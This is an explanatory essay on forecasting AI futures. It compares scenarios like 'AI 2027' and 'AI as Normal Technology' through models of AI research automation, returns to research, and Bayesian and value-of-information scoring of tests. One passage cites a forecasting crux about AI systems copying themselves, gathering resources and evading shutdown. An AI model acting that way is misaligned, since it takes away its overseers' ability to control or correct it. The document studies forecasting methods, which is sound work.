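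The capability crux is whether developers can reach AGI by giving existing kinds of AI more data and computing power. People who think so point to scaling laws, the regular relationships between those inputs and performance, which have held over several orders of magnitude. Others argue that current systems lack abilities such as causal reasoning, and that developers will run out of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032.

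Sarma and colleagues expect the most informative evidence to come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. Both camps expect such runs to raise benchmark scores, so the scores alone won't do much to show which camp is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge across many fields, scores had risen from about 8% to 37% by the time the RAND team wrote. The camps disagree about whether such gains carry over to genuinely new tasks, and nobody yet has a reliable way to tell generalisation from skilful interpolation between known examples.

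The diffusion crux is how quickly AGI would transform the economy once it existed. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, yet a study of the Danish labour market found minimal effects up to early 2024. This fits both slow diffusion and the early years of a fast transformation, because firms often reorganise for a long time before a new technology raises their productivity. Sarma and colleagues doubt that such evidence will gradually resolve the crux. We may have to wait for far more capable systems and see how they deal with regulators and reluctant organisations, or develop a theory of which abilities would be enough to overcome them.

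The third crux is the speed of takeoff, the growth in AI capability after systems reach human level at key tasks. Researchers define this speed in different ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence and calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, uses economic growth instead and calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, so even this "slow" takeoff would be far faster than world output has ever grown. Two people could expect exactly the same events and still disagree about whether the takeoff was slow, so forecasters have to define takeoff speed before they predict it.

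Sarma and colleagues think that measuring AI's contribution to AI research would provide the most direct evidence on takeoff. But they add that a company might automate more and more of its research just to maintain its current pace, because new ideas become harder to find. A test therefore has to measure both the share of the work that AI does and the resulting progress.

They derive four positions from the cruxes:

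| Position | Capability | Diffusion | Takeoff | Arrival of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | Existing designs suffice, with small improvements | Probably rapid | AI research by AI compresses it | Late 2020s to early 2030s |
| Paradigm shift advocate (nearer end) | Scaling helps, but AGI needs some new designs | Uncertain | Gradual | Mid-2030s to 2040s |
| Paradigm shift advocate (sceptical end) | Deep learning has fundamental limits | Not specified | Too early to ask | 2050s or later |
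| Economic sceptic | Progress may be fast | Slow, because of barriers to deployment | May happen in laboratories without reaching the economy | Views vary; economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

Sarma and colleagues treat *AI 2027* as the most detailed statement of scaling maximalism and cite Narayanan and Kapoor for economic scepticism. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the sceptic label, since they compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects. The table still helps to locate their dispute with *AI 2027*. Both positions allow rapid technical progress, so the capability crux barely distinguishes them.

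The four positions do not cover all 12 combinations of the two answers on capability, two on diffusion and three on takeoff (gradual, rapid, or held back by lasting bottlenecks). One missing combination is a world in which AGI requires a new paradigm but takeoff is rapid once somebody finds one. An observer who relied on the table might see scaling stall and wrongly conclude that a rapid takeoff was no longer possible. The cruxes also omit human control of AI, although Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence that people can keep control is one of their sharpest differences with *AI 2027*.

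### Four models of AI research automation

The takeoff crux turns on AI research automation, the use of AI systems to do the work of developing better AI systems. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a workshop on it in July 2025. Participants included Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and people often talked past one another because they pictured the process differently. In their report on the workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, describe four such pictures:

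- In the explosion model, AI does an ever larger share of the research. It might make research 20% more productive at first, then 10 times, 100 times and 1,000 times. The faster pace soon clears away any remaining bottlenecks, and people drop out of the process.
- In the fizzle model, AI also takes over more and more of the research, but each round of improvement is too small to sustain the next. Capabilities level off fairly early.
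- In the Amdahl's law model, AI automates some activities, such as writing code and running experiments, but others stay with people. Devising whole research programmes might be one of these. The work that AI can't do limits the overall pace.
- In the expanding pie model, researchers keep discovering that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Progress may be very fast, but people remain central to it.

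Amdahl's law comes from computer science, where it describes how much a program gains when engineers speed up only part of it. If AI makes a fraction p of the work s times as fast, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The denominator is the share of the original time that the work still takes. Suppose AI does 30% of the work 10 times as fast. That part shrinks to 3% of the original time and the other 70% is unchanged, so the work takes 73% as long and goes 1.37 times as fast. If AI does 90% of the work instantly, the remaining 10% still limits the speedup to 10 times.

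We can also run the formula backwards to find how much of the work AI must accelerate in a given scenario. For the 4-fold, 25-fold and 2,000-fold speedups in *AI 2027*, AI would have to accelerate at least 75%, 96% and 99.95% of the original working time, respectively. Evidence that AI can't shorten 5% of that time would be a strong argument against the 25-fold figure, because it would limit the speedup to 20-fold.

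Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. If this work now took no time and everything else were unchanged, Anthropic's research would go 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be higher, because AI also helps with the rest of the work and was already writing over 80% of the company's approved code in May. It could be lower if researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

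The expanding pie model drops the formula's assumption that the list of tasks is fixed. If AI instantly does 90 hours of a project that used to take 100, the speedup is 10. If progress also comes to require 20 hours of a new kind of human work, the project takes 30 hours and the speedup is only 3.3. But the new work may make each project more valuable, so progress can speed up by more than that.

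### A model of the feedback loop

The explosion and fizzle scenarios differ in how much improvement a given amount of research produces. Economists express this as the returns to research effort, r. Let the level of AI software be the amount of research work that AI can do on a given stock of hardware. Then r is the number of times this level doubles when the total research done so far doubles. For example, if the level doubles twice, r is 2.

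A simple model of the loop has two equations. S is the software level, C is the cumulative research input, t is time and k is a constant:

S = C^r

dC/dt = k × S

The first equation gives the returns to research. In the second, research input per unit of time is proportional to the software level. This holds only if AI does all of the research and the hardware is fixed, so that software twice as good does twice as much research each month.

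Each doubling of S requires 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the doubling before it, but AI does that research twice as fast. Dividing the first number by the second shows how long each doubling takes compared with the last:

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

If r is 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much research as the last and takes 0.89 times as long, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much research and takes 1.35 times as long, so progress slows. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time.

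Small differences in r compound over successive doublings. Suppose the first doubling takes three months. Ten doublings, which improve the software about 1,000-fold, would take 19 months if r is 1.2, 30 months if it is 1, and more than 13 years if it is 0.7.

Taken literally, the model implies that software becomes infinitely good in finite time whenever r is above 1. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, avoids this by setting a limit on software progress and letting r fall as software approaches it. Forethought guesses that training could become between a million and 10 million billion times more efficient after full automation before reaching that limit.

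Forethought also accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work and competing for the same compute. In its central estimate, doubling the AI workforce makes progress only 23% faster instead of twice as fast. Each doubling then takes 0.97 times as long as the last if r is 1.2, and 1.09 times as long if r is 0.7. Suppose again that the first doubling takes three months. In the simple model, the fifth would take 1.9 months if r is 1.2 and 9.8 months if r is 0.7, a difference that would be easy to notice. With Forethought's correction, the fifth would take 2.6 and 4.3 months, a much smaller difference.

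### Estimates of the returns to research

Forethought's median for r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Its starting point is data on computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. Forethought then adjusted this figure in several steps:

1. It raised the estimate to 2.8, because better training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper.
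2. It went up to 4 to include improvements that developers make after the main training run.
3. It came down to 3, because compute for experiments would stop growing.
4. It fell to 1.7, because researchers would no longer have ever larger hardware for which to invent new methods.
5. It ended at 1.2, because the easiest improvements will already be gone by the time AI automates research.

The steps are reasonable, but several of them are largely guesswork, and each is big enough to matter when the threshold is 1.

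Other estimates also lie on both sides of the threshold. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at this level after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months. But Ege Erdil and colleagues had earlier estimated r at 0.83 for computer chess.

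One reason for the spread is that nobody knows how fast software is improving now. The research group Epoch AI publishes estimates of the rate, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* presents two corrections that pull in opposite directions:

- Some estimates of r assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year. The essay's best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Since r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research, moving from 3-fold to 10-fold would roughly double it.
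- Much of the measured progress may come from a few inventions that pay off more as training runs grow. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. If progress depends on ever larger runs, it would slow down on fixed hardware, and the usual estimates of r are too high.

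The second correction relies on small experiments, whose authors extrapolated the results across five orders of magnitude. The essay's author still leans toward expecting no explosion, because they expect limits on compute to be strong.

The newest estimate, from Tadepalli (2026) in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, drops the condition of full automation. In this model, the share of research tasks that AI can do and the work it gets from each unit of compute both have to grow fast enough. If the share grows too slowly, the tasks left to people become a bottleneck, and if the work per unit of compute does, a fixed stock of compute has to cover more and more tasks. Each condition has its own version of r, which has to exceed 1.

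Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for the share of tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both conditions held in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it reflects only the spread of the published data and leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments.

The simulations are more useful for deciding what to measure. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Knowing the exact rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with only 24% for knowing all the other inputs together.

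### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. If hardware is fixed, a growing workforce of AI researchers may have to wait to run experiments. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra thinking can replace extra compute. If it is above 1, better planning can make up for a shortage of experiments. If it is below 1, research output has a ceiling no matter how many researchers there are, and an explosion could happen only if new ideas became easier to find as software improved.

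Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from the wages, staff numbers and compute costs of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got 2.58 when they counted total research compute, which makes an explosion plausible, but −0.10 when they counted the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

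The disagreement is therefore over whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in the largest models. If they can, the higher estimate is the relevant one. If they have to test ideas at nearly full scale, the lower one is. The data are too limited to show which is right, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024.

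A large acceleration is also possible with an elasticity below 1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a case with an elasticity of about 0.83, in which progress could still become about 32 times as fast with fixed compute and unlimited labour. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same formula limits the speed-up to a factor of 2. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* objects that this type of formula describes research at a single moment, whereas an explosion unfolds over time.

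### What the four models predict

This table lists what each of CSET's four models predicts for quantities that an observer inside an AI company could track. Where Toner and colleagues give no explicit prediction, the entry is inferred from their description. The last column marks where models make the same prediction, so observing that quantity can't tell them apart.

| Observable | Explosion | Fizzle | Amdahl's law | Expanding pie | Same prediction |
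|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of today's research tasks that AI does | Rises to nearly all | Rises to nearly all | Rises, then stops short | Rises, perhaps to nearly all | All four at first; explosion and fizzle throughout |
| Time for software efficiency to double on fixed hardware | Keeps shrinking | Shrinks at first, then grows | Shrinks to a limit | Often shrinks, with no fixed pattern | All four at first |
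| Work left for human researchers | Almost none | Less and less | The same hard tasks each year | New kinds of task each year | Explosion and fizzle |
| AI compared with top human researchers | Far better | Levels off early | Worse at some lasting tasks | Worse at the newest tasks | Amdahl's law and expanding pie, unless the observer records which tasks |

Companies report the share of tasks that AI does more readily than any other figure, but early growth in that share is consistent with every model. Anthropic's rise from 1% to 26% is therefore poor evidence for an explosion, even though an explosion would have to begin with a similar rise. A yearly list of what human researchers spend their time on would better distinguish Amdahl's law from the expanding pie. Toner and colleagues caution that even good data may not settle the dispute, since each camp can explain away contrary results.

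*AI 2027* depends on the explosion model. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept any of the four models and still claim that economic change will be slow. However, AI that was far better than people at everything would contradict their predictions about forecasting and persuasion.

Explosion and fizzle are the hardest pair to tell apart in time, because full automation would speed up research before r had made much difference. Forethought puts software's recent doubling time at three months and expects automation to make progress about eight times as fast at first, so the first doubling would take about 11 days. With Forethought's correction for duplicated work and r held constant, the fifth doubling would take 10 days if r is 1.2 and 16 days if it is 0.7. An observer might recognise the difference by then, but the software would already have improved 32-fold, in under eight weeks in the first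 case and about ten weeks in the second.

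## Measuring how well a test separates two scenarios

When two scenarios make different predictions about the same quantity, we need to know how much the difference helps us tell them apart. Most indicators are somewhat informative but not decisive. We may have to choose between a test with a rare result that would nearly settle the question and one with a common result that would shift opinion a little. There are several scores for comparing such tests, but they can rank the same tests differently.

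### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result under one scenario divided by its probability under another. For the driver whose car would not start, the probability of bright headlights was 98% if the tank was empty and 2% if the battery was flat, so the ratio is 49. If a result is equally probable under both scenarios, the ratio is 1 and the result gives us no reason to change our minds.

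Bayes' rule turns the ratio into a change of belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, here the probability of scenario A divided by the probability of scenario B:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Suppose A and B are the only candidates and we give A a 20% chance, so the odds of A are 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. We then look for a result that has a probability of 0.6 under A and 0.2 under B, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. If we observe it, the odds rise to 0.75 and the probability of A to 43%. If we don't, the likelihood ratio is 0.5, because the absence of the result has a probability of 0.4 under A and 0.8 under B. The odds then fall to 0.125 and the probability of A to 11%.

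The ratio is useful under deep uncertainty because two camps that will never agree on how likely the scenarios are may still agree on what each scenario predicts, and therefore on the ratio. Someone who started at 80% would use the same numbers and end up at 92% if the test produced the result, or 67% if it didn't.

Nobody can expect a test to shift their belief in their favoured direction on average. The person at 20% has a 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 28%, chance of seeing the result. Their belief would rise to 43% if they saw it and fall to 11% if they didn't, so their expected belief after the test is 0.28 × 43% + 0.72 × 11%, which is still 20%. Someone who is sure that next year's data will make *AI 2027* look more likely should already consider it more likely.

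### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence analysts often have to compare explanations without numbers. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed a method for this called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Its central idea is diagnosticity, which is how much a piece of evidence helps an analyst judge which hypotheses are more likely.

In Heuer's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (1999), the analyst draws a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Working row by row, they mark each item of evidence as consistent with each hypothesis, inconsistent with it, or irrelevant. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH part 1)*, a guide for computer security analysts, also has them rate how credible and relevant each item is.

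An analyst who looks for evidence that fits one hypothesis at a time will usually find plenty, and may not notice that the same evidence fits the rivals equally well. Working along the rows, by checking each piece of evidence against every hypothesis, exposes such evidence. The analyst then sets it aside because it can't affect the choice.

This matrix applies the method to the two standing scenarios. The first two rows describe things that have happened, and the others describe possible future observations.

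| Evidence | *AI 2027* | *AI as Normal Technology* | Diagnostic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents were unreliable in 2025 | Consistent | Consistent | No |
| AI went from software tasks of minutes to tasks of hours between 2024 and 2026 | Consistent | Consistent | No |
| AI capabilities stagnate for years before AI automates research | Inconsistent | Consistent | Yes |
| Civilian ministries hand consequential decisions to new AI systems within months | Consistent | Inconsistent | Yes |
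| AI predicts elections far better than trained teams do | Consistent | Inconsistent | Yes |

The analyst then tries to disprove the hypotheses and favours the one with the least evidence against it, even if more evidence fits another. Before reporting a conclusion, they check whether it depends on a few pieces of evidence that might be wrong.

The matrix is a coarse substitute for likelihood ratios. A result with a probability of 0.6 under A and 0.2 under B contradicts neither scenario, so an analyst could easily mark it as consistent with both and set it aside, even though it would more than double the probability of A in the example above. The second row of the table has this problem, because rapid gains slightly favour *AI 2027*. The emphasis on disproof can also mislead, because under Bayes' rule evidence against B is evidence for A when they are the only candidates. *Value of Information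 for Argumentation based Intelligence Analysis* (2021) accordingly gives value to evidence that supports a hypothesis as well as to evidence that refutes one.

Experiments on ACH have been discouraging. The 2004 experiment mentioned earlier found a benefit only among people without a background in intelligence. Dhami and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use ACH or not on a task with known correct probabilities. The analysts trained in ACH did not follow all of its steps. The evidence that ACH reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate. Diagnosticity follows from Bayes' rule and doesn't depend on these results, but they are a reason not to trust a completed matrix more than the individual judgements in it.

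### Expected information gain

To choose a test in advance, we need the chance of each result as well as its likelihood ratio. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956 that we score an experiment by how much uncertainty it removes on average. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, in units called bits. For a belief with probability p it is

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit at 50%, 0.722 bits at 20% and zero when we are certain. Lindley's score is then

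expected information gain = H(belief before the test) − average H(belief after the test)

The average weights each possible result by its chance of occurring. This table compares the test from the earlier example with one that has a rarer and more dramatic result. In both cases, A starts with a 20% chance.

| | Rare, dramatic result | Common, modest result |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under A | 5% | 60% |
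| Probability under B | 0.1% | 20% |
| Likelihood ratio | 50 | 3 |
| Overall chance of the result | 1.1% | 28% |
| Belief in A after the result | 93% | 43% |
| Belief in A without the result | 19% | 11% |
| Expected information gain | 0.020 bits | 0.084 bits |

For the modest test, the calculation is 0.722 − (0.28 × 0.985 + 0.72 × 0.503) = 0.084. The test is about four times as informative as the dramatic one, even though its result would change our minds far less. This is because the dramatic result will almost certainly not occur, and its absence would barely change our estimates.

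In *Conditional Trees*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts for early signs of catastrophe from AI. The experts tended to propose dramatic but unlikely events rather than less dramatic, more likely ones, and the interviewers suspect that their own technique encouraged this.

An individual result can leave us less certain than before. When the modest result raises the probability of A from 20% to 43%, entropy rises from 0.722 to 0.985 bits, because 43% is closer to an even chance. The average gain is never negative, but someone who judges a test by whether one result made them more certain could dismiss a good test.

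### Choosing experiments that discriminate

Statisticians apply this reasoning in optimal experimental design, where they score each possible experiment and choose the one with the highest score. The best choice depends on their purpose, since an experiment that measures a quantity precisely under one model may be useless for deciding between two models.

Suppose a chemist has two models of a reaction and can measure its yield to within about 2 percentage points. At a low temperature, the models predict yields of 40% and 41%, so the measurement can't separate them. At a high temperature, they predict 40% and 70%, so one measurement would probably separate them. Measuring the share of research tasks that AI does in the first years of automation is like measuring the yield at the low temperature, because all four of CSET's models predict that the share will rise.

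Sometimes no available experiment can tell two scenarios apart. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) examined 60 simulated organisms, each with a hidden fault. The researchers could test every possible fault with every permitted experiment. In 14 organisms, only the true fault fitted the initial symptoms. In 7, at least one other fault would have produced the same outcomes in every experiment, so no strategy could have ruled it out. In the remaining 39, the right experiment could identify the true fault. Nobody can simulate the future of AI in this way, so we usually can't tell whether any experiment could separate a given pair of scenarios.

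Requiring every theory to make a prediction creates another difficulty. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes a project in which supporters of rival theories of consciousness designed experiments together. Some theories needed extra assumptions to produce a prediction, and their supporters then had little confidence in it. Looking for shared ground can also lead to tests of peripheral claims. Scenario builders face the same trade-off. Both AI camps could probably give a probability for next year's benchmark scores, but neither camp's view depends much on those scores.

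### Value of information and percent of maximum

FRI has adapted information gain to questions about people's beliefs. In its studies, the "ultimate question" U is whether AI will cause human extinction, or a comparable catastrophe, by 2100, and each crux c is an earlier event. Appendices to *Conditional Trees* and to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues define the scores.

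The building block is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a probability p is from another probability q:

KL(p ‖ q) = p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

The value of information (VOI) is the average divergence between a person's new belief and their present one. P(U|c) is their belief in U if the crux event happens, and P(U|¬c) is their belief if it doesn't:

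VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c) ‖ P(U)) + P(¬c) × KL(P(U|¬c) ‖ P(U))

VOI equals expected information gain if the person's beliefs are coherent, so that the two conditional beliefs average out to the present one. To apply VOI to a pair of scenarios, we can let U stand for "A is right and B is wrong".

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the formula with a worried participant who gives catastrophe a 25% chance and a crux event a 20% chance. The event would be good news. If it happened, the participant's estimate would fall to 6.2%, and otherwise it would rise to 29.7%. With logarithms to base 2, the divergences are 0.178 and 0.0082 bits:

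VOI = 0.2 × 0.178 + 0.8 × 0.0082 = 0.042 bits

This number means little without something to compare it with. The most that anyone could learn is the answer to U itself, which would remove all of their uncertainty. FRI therefore reports VOI as a percentage of that maximum:

percent of maximum VOI = VOI / H(P(U))

The entropy of a 25% belief is 0.811 bits, so the crux provides 5.2% of the maximum. Rosenberg and colleagues give a matching illustration for a sceptic who puts catastrophe at 1%. The sceptic's crux also has a 20% chance of happening, and would change the estimate to 3.37% if it happened and 0.41% if it didn't. It provides only 0.0077 bits, but the entropy of a 1% belief is just 0.081 bits, so this is 9.5% of the maximum. The sceptic's crux therefore removes nearly twice as large a share of the uncertainty as the worried participant's, even though it provides less than a fifth as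 many bits.

VOI also depends on how likely the person thinks the crux event is. One of FRI's cruxes was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, gather resources and evade shutdown. When Rosenberg and colleagues replaced the sceptics' probability for this event with the worried group's, the sceptics' median VOI was over 100 times higher. Someone may therefore have a low VOI for an event that would change their mind, simply because they don't expect it to happen.

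These scores measure changes in belief. They don't measure the decision value of information, which is how much an answer would improve a choice.

### Value of discrimination

A question can be informative to two people without bringing them closer together. The value of discrimination (VOD) measures the expected change in their disagreement. FRI defines the disagreement between belief a and belief b as the divergence in both directions:

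D(a, b) = KL(a ‖ b) + KL(b ‖ a)

VOD is the present disagreement minus the average disagreement once the answer is known:

VOD = D now − [P*(c) × D if c happens + P*(¬c) × D if it doesn't]

P*(c) is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the crux event, calculated from the geometric mean of their odds (the square root of the product). The crux should narrow the disagreement if VOD is positive and widen it if VOD is negative. Percent of maximum VOD is VOD / D now.

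In FRI's example, Alice gives AGI a 99% chance and doom a 60% chance, whether or not AGI arrives. Bob gives AGI a 1% chance. He puts doom at 60% with AGI and 0.4% without it, or about 1% overall. In base-10 logarithms, which reproduce FRI's figures, their current disagreement about doom is 1.28. It would fall to zero if AGI arrived and rise to 1.53 if it didn't. Alice's odds on AGI are 99 to 1 and Bob's are 1 to 99, so the compromise probability of AGI is 50%. Their expected disagreement after learning whether AGI arrives is therefore half of 1.53, or 0.765. VOD is 1.28 − 0.765, or about 0.52, which is 40% of their current disagreement.

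The example shows why a search for tests needs both scores. The question has zero VOI for Alice because the answer would not affect her view of doom, yet it is an excellent question for the pair. The example also shows a weakness in VOD. Alice is nearly sure that the disagreement will vanish and Bob is nearly sure that it will grow, so neither of them would predict the expected narrowing of 40%.

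We can also calculate VOD for the test with a likelihood ratio of 3. If one person gives A a 20% chance, the other gives it 80%, and they agree on the likelihoods, the test would remove about 11% of their disagreement on average. Even good tests usually narrow a wide gap only a little, so bringing firm opponents together takes several good tests or one with a very large likelihood ratio.

### Measuring information after the fact

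FRI's scores rely on what people expect to believe later, and those expectations may be wrong. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) used actual changes of belief instead. It took 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, where the price reflects the traders' combined estimate of an event's probability. Eight AI models each proposed a crux for every question. *CruxBench* then compared the average price in the 24 hours before each crux was settled with the average in the 24 hours after.

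They could not calculate the VOI of any one crux, because only one of its two outcomes happened. But the average divergence over many cruxes is a fair estimate of their average VOI. Cruxes from the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, and moments chosen at random averaged 0.007 bits. The largest price movement in each period, which can be identified only in hindsight, averaged 0.129 bits. Some of the measured movement must come from unrelated news, which is why the random moments score above zero.

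Small differences in wording had a large effect. For a question about whether anyone would return jewels stolen from the Louvre, one model's indicator was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another's was whether a suspect would be both arrested and charged. The arrests moved the market by 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later and moved it by only 0.002 bits, because traders had already reacted to the arrests. An indicator of AI progress can lose its value in the same way if it requires confirmation that arrives after people have changed their minds.

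### Correlated indicators

When results are independent, we can multiply their likelihood ratios. Three results with a ratio of 3 each give a combined ratio of 27, which would raise the probability of A from 20% to 87%. But if the three results always occur together, they count as one result, and the probability should rise only to 43%.

The independence has to hold within each scenario, meaning that if we knew which scenario was true, one result would not help us predict another. Many indicators of AI progress fail this condition. METR's measurements of task length, scores on programming benchmarks and the share of a company's code that AI writes all rise when AI gets better at programming. Anyone who treats each as separate evidence for *AI 2027* counts the same improvement three times.

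The remedy is to ask how probable the second result is once we have seen the first. Suppose two indicators each have a ratio of 3, but after the first has appeared, the second has a probability of 0.9 under A and 0.75 under B. The second indicator's ratio is then only 1.2, so the combined ratio is 3.6 rather than 9, and the probability of A rises to 47% rather than 69%.

VOI has the same problem, and the scores of overlapping indicators can add up to more than the total uncertainty. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how strongly their cruxes are correlated, so they can't work out how people would respond to several answers at once. McCaslin and colleagues tried to find out by asking forecasters about combinations of four questions. Four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible combinations of answers, which is manageable, but ten have 1,024.

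Indicators can also provide more evidence together than separately, which a list that scores each one on its own would miss. Highly capable AI is compatible with both scenarios, and so is slow adoption by civilian government in the next few years. But if AI had already taken over AI research and far surpassed human experts, several more years of slow adoption would count heavily against *AI 2027*.

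### A scenario missing from the list

All of these calculations assume that one of the listed scenarios is true. Heuer warns that people are bad at thinking of all the possibilities, and an analyst who never considers the right hypothesis can't choose it. Bayes' rule doesn't correct for a missing scenario, because it divides all the probability among the listed ones.

Suppose an observer gives *AI 2027* and the normal technology view a 50% probability each. AI then causes mass unemployment within a few years, even though it is no better than most people at most tasks and has not sped up AI research much. Say this outcome had a 2% chance under *AI 2027*, in which the automation of AI research comes first, and a 0.1% chance under the normal technology view, which predicts slow diffusion. The likelihood ratio is 20, so the observer becomes about 95% confident in *AI 2027* and prepares for superintelligence.

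We can now add a third scenario, the Government Office for Science's Transformation Economy, in which AI matches most people and widespread job losses follow. If it starts with a 10% probability, the other two start with 45% each, and the observed events are 50% likely under it, the same evidence raises Transformation Economy to 84% and lowers *AI 2027* to 15%. The ratio of 20 between the original two scenarios was correct, but the observer was wrong to treat it as strong evidence that *AI 2027* was true.

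Under the two original scenarios, the observer should have given these events only about a 1% chance, which was a warning sign. A result that is very improbable under every candidate scenario is a reason to look for another candidate before updating. Some analysts reserve some probability for "something else". This prevents false certainty but doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can say how likely a result is under a scenario nobody has described.

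If two scenarios give the same probability to every possible result of a test, the test's expected information gain is zero, and an analyst who ranks tests by that score will discard it. But that test may be the only one that could show that both scenarios are wrong, so it is worth watching a few quantities on which the rival camps confidently agree.

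## Ranking tests when probabilities are only bounds

The likelihood ratio and expected information gain both require an exact probability for each result under each scenario, and few people can honestly supply one. For example, a careful analyst might say that if *AI 2027* were right, there would be a 50% to 90% chance that civilian ministries would hand consequential decisions to new AI systems within months. We can calculate with those bounds directly. Putting a single number such as 70% into the formulas would hide how little the analyst knows.

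### A committee of probabilities

In *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, Walley (1991) argued that when we have little evidence about a claim, our probability for it should be imprecise. The usual way to represent such a belief is with a set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee. Each member assigns an exact probability to every claim, and the members differ where the evidence allows. When a result comes in, each member updates by Bayes' rule, and their updated probabilities form the new set.

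The committee can stand for one undecided person or for several people who disagree. Averaging the members' probabilities can produce a belief that none of them holds. Suppose two camps agree that two events are independent, but one camp gives each event a 1/3 chance and the other gives each a 2/3 chance. The first camp then gives a 1/9 chance that both events happen and the second gives 4/9, which averages to about 28%. But the average chance for each event alone is 1/2, so if the events were independent, the chance of both would be 25%. The averaged opinion therefore treats the events as correlated, which neither camp believes.

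### A worked example

Suppose A and B are the only candidate scenarios, and the committee's probability for A ranges from 5% to 60%. A certain test result has a probability of 50% to 90% if A is true and 5% to 30% if B is true. We then observe that result.

The likelihood ratio is lowest if we combine A's lowest value with B's highest, which gives 0.5 / 0.3, or 1.67. It is highest if we do the opposite, which gives 0.9 / 0.05, or 18. We apply the lowest ratio to the lowest starting belief and the highest ratio to the highest:

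lowest odds of A = (0.05 / 0.95) × 1.67 = 0.088, a probability of 8%

highest odds of A = (0.6 / 0.4) × 18 = 27, a probability of 96%

Every member now considers A more likely than before, but the range of their probabilities has grown from 55 percentage points to 88. The members started with different beliefs, and they also disagree about how strong the evidence is. Before the result, the highest odds in the committee were 28.5 times the lowest. The members' likelihood ratios vary by a factor of 10.8, so the highest odds are now 308 times the lowest. If everyone had agreed on the likelihood ratio, the highest odds would still be 28.5 times the lowest.

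More evidence can still bring the members' probabilities closer together. After six such results, independent of one another within each scenario, every member would give A at least a 53% chance.

However, the starting range must leave out the extremes. A committee whose beliefs in A run from 0 to 100% will still have that range after any inconclusive result. Members at 0 and 100% won't change their beliefs, and every belief in between can be reached from some starting belief. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Walley attributed it to claiming complete ignorance, and pointed out that slightly narrower starting ranges can give reasonable conclusions. Someone who says that the probability of *AI 2027* could be anything therefore can't learn from inconclusive results until they rule out some probabilities.

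### Ranges that do not overlap

Now suppose that the result has a probability between 0.3 and 0.8 under A, and between 0.2 and 0.6 under B. The likelihood ratio lies between 0.5 and 4, so the result might favour either scenario. The range of belief in A would widen from 5%–60% to 3%–86%, with some members moving up and others down.

The first test's likelihood ranges don't overlap, so we know which scenario each outcome favors. When A's lowest probability for the result is above B's highest, every possible likelihood ratio of A to B is greater than 1, so the result favors A. The absence of the result is then always less likely under A than under B, so the absence favors B. This suggests preferring tests whose likelihood ranges don't overlap.

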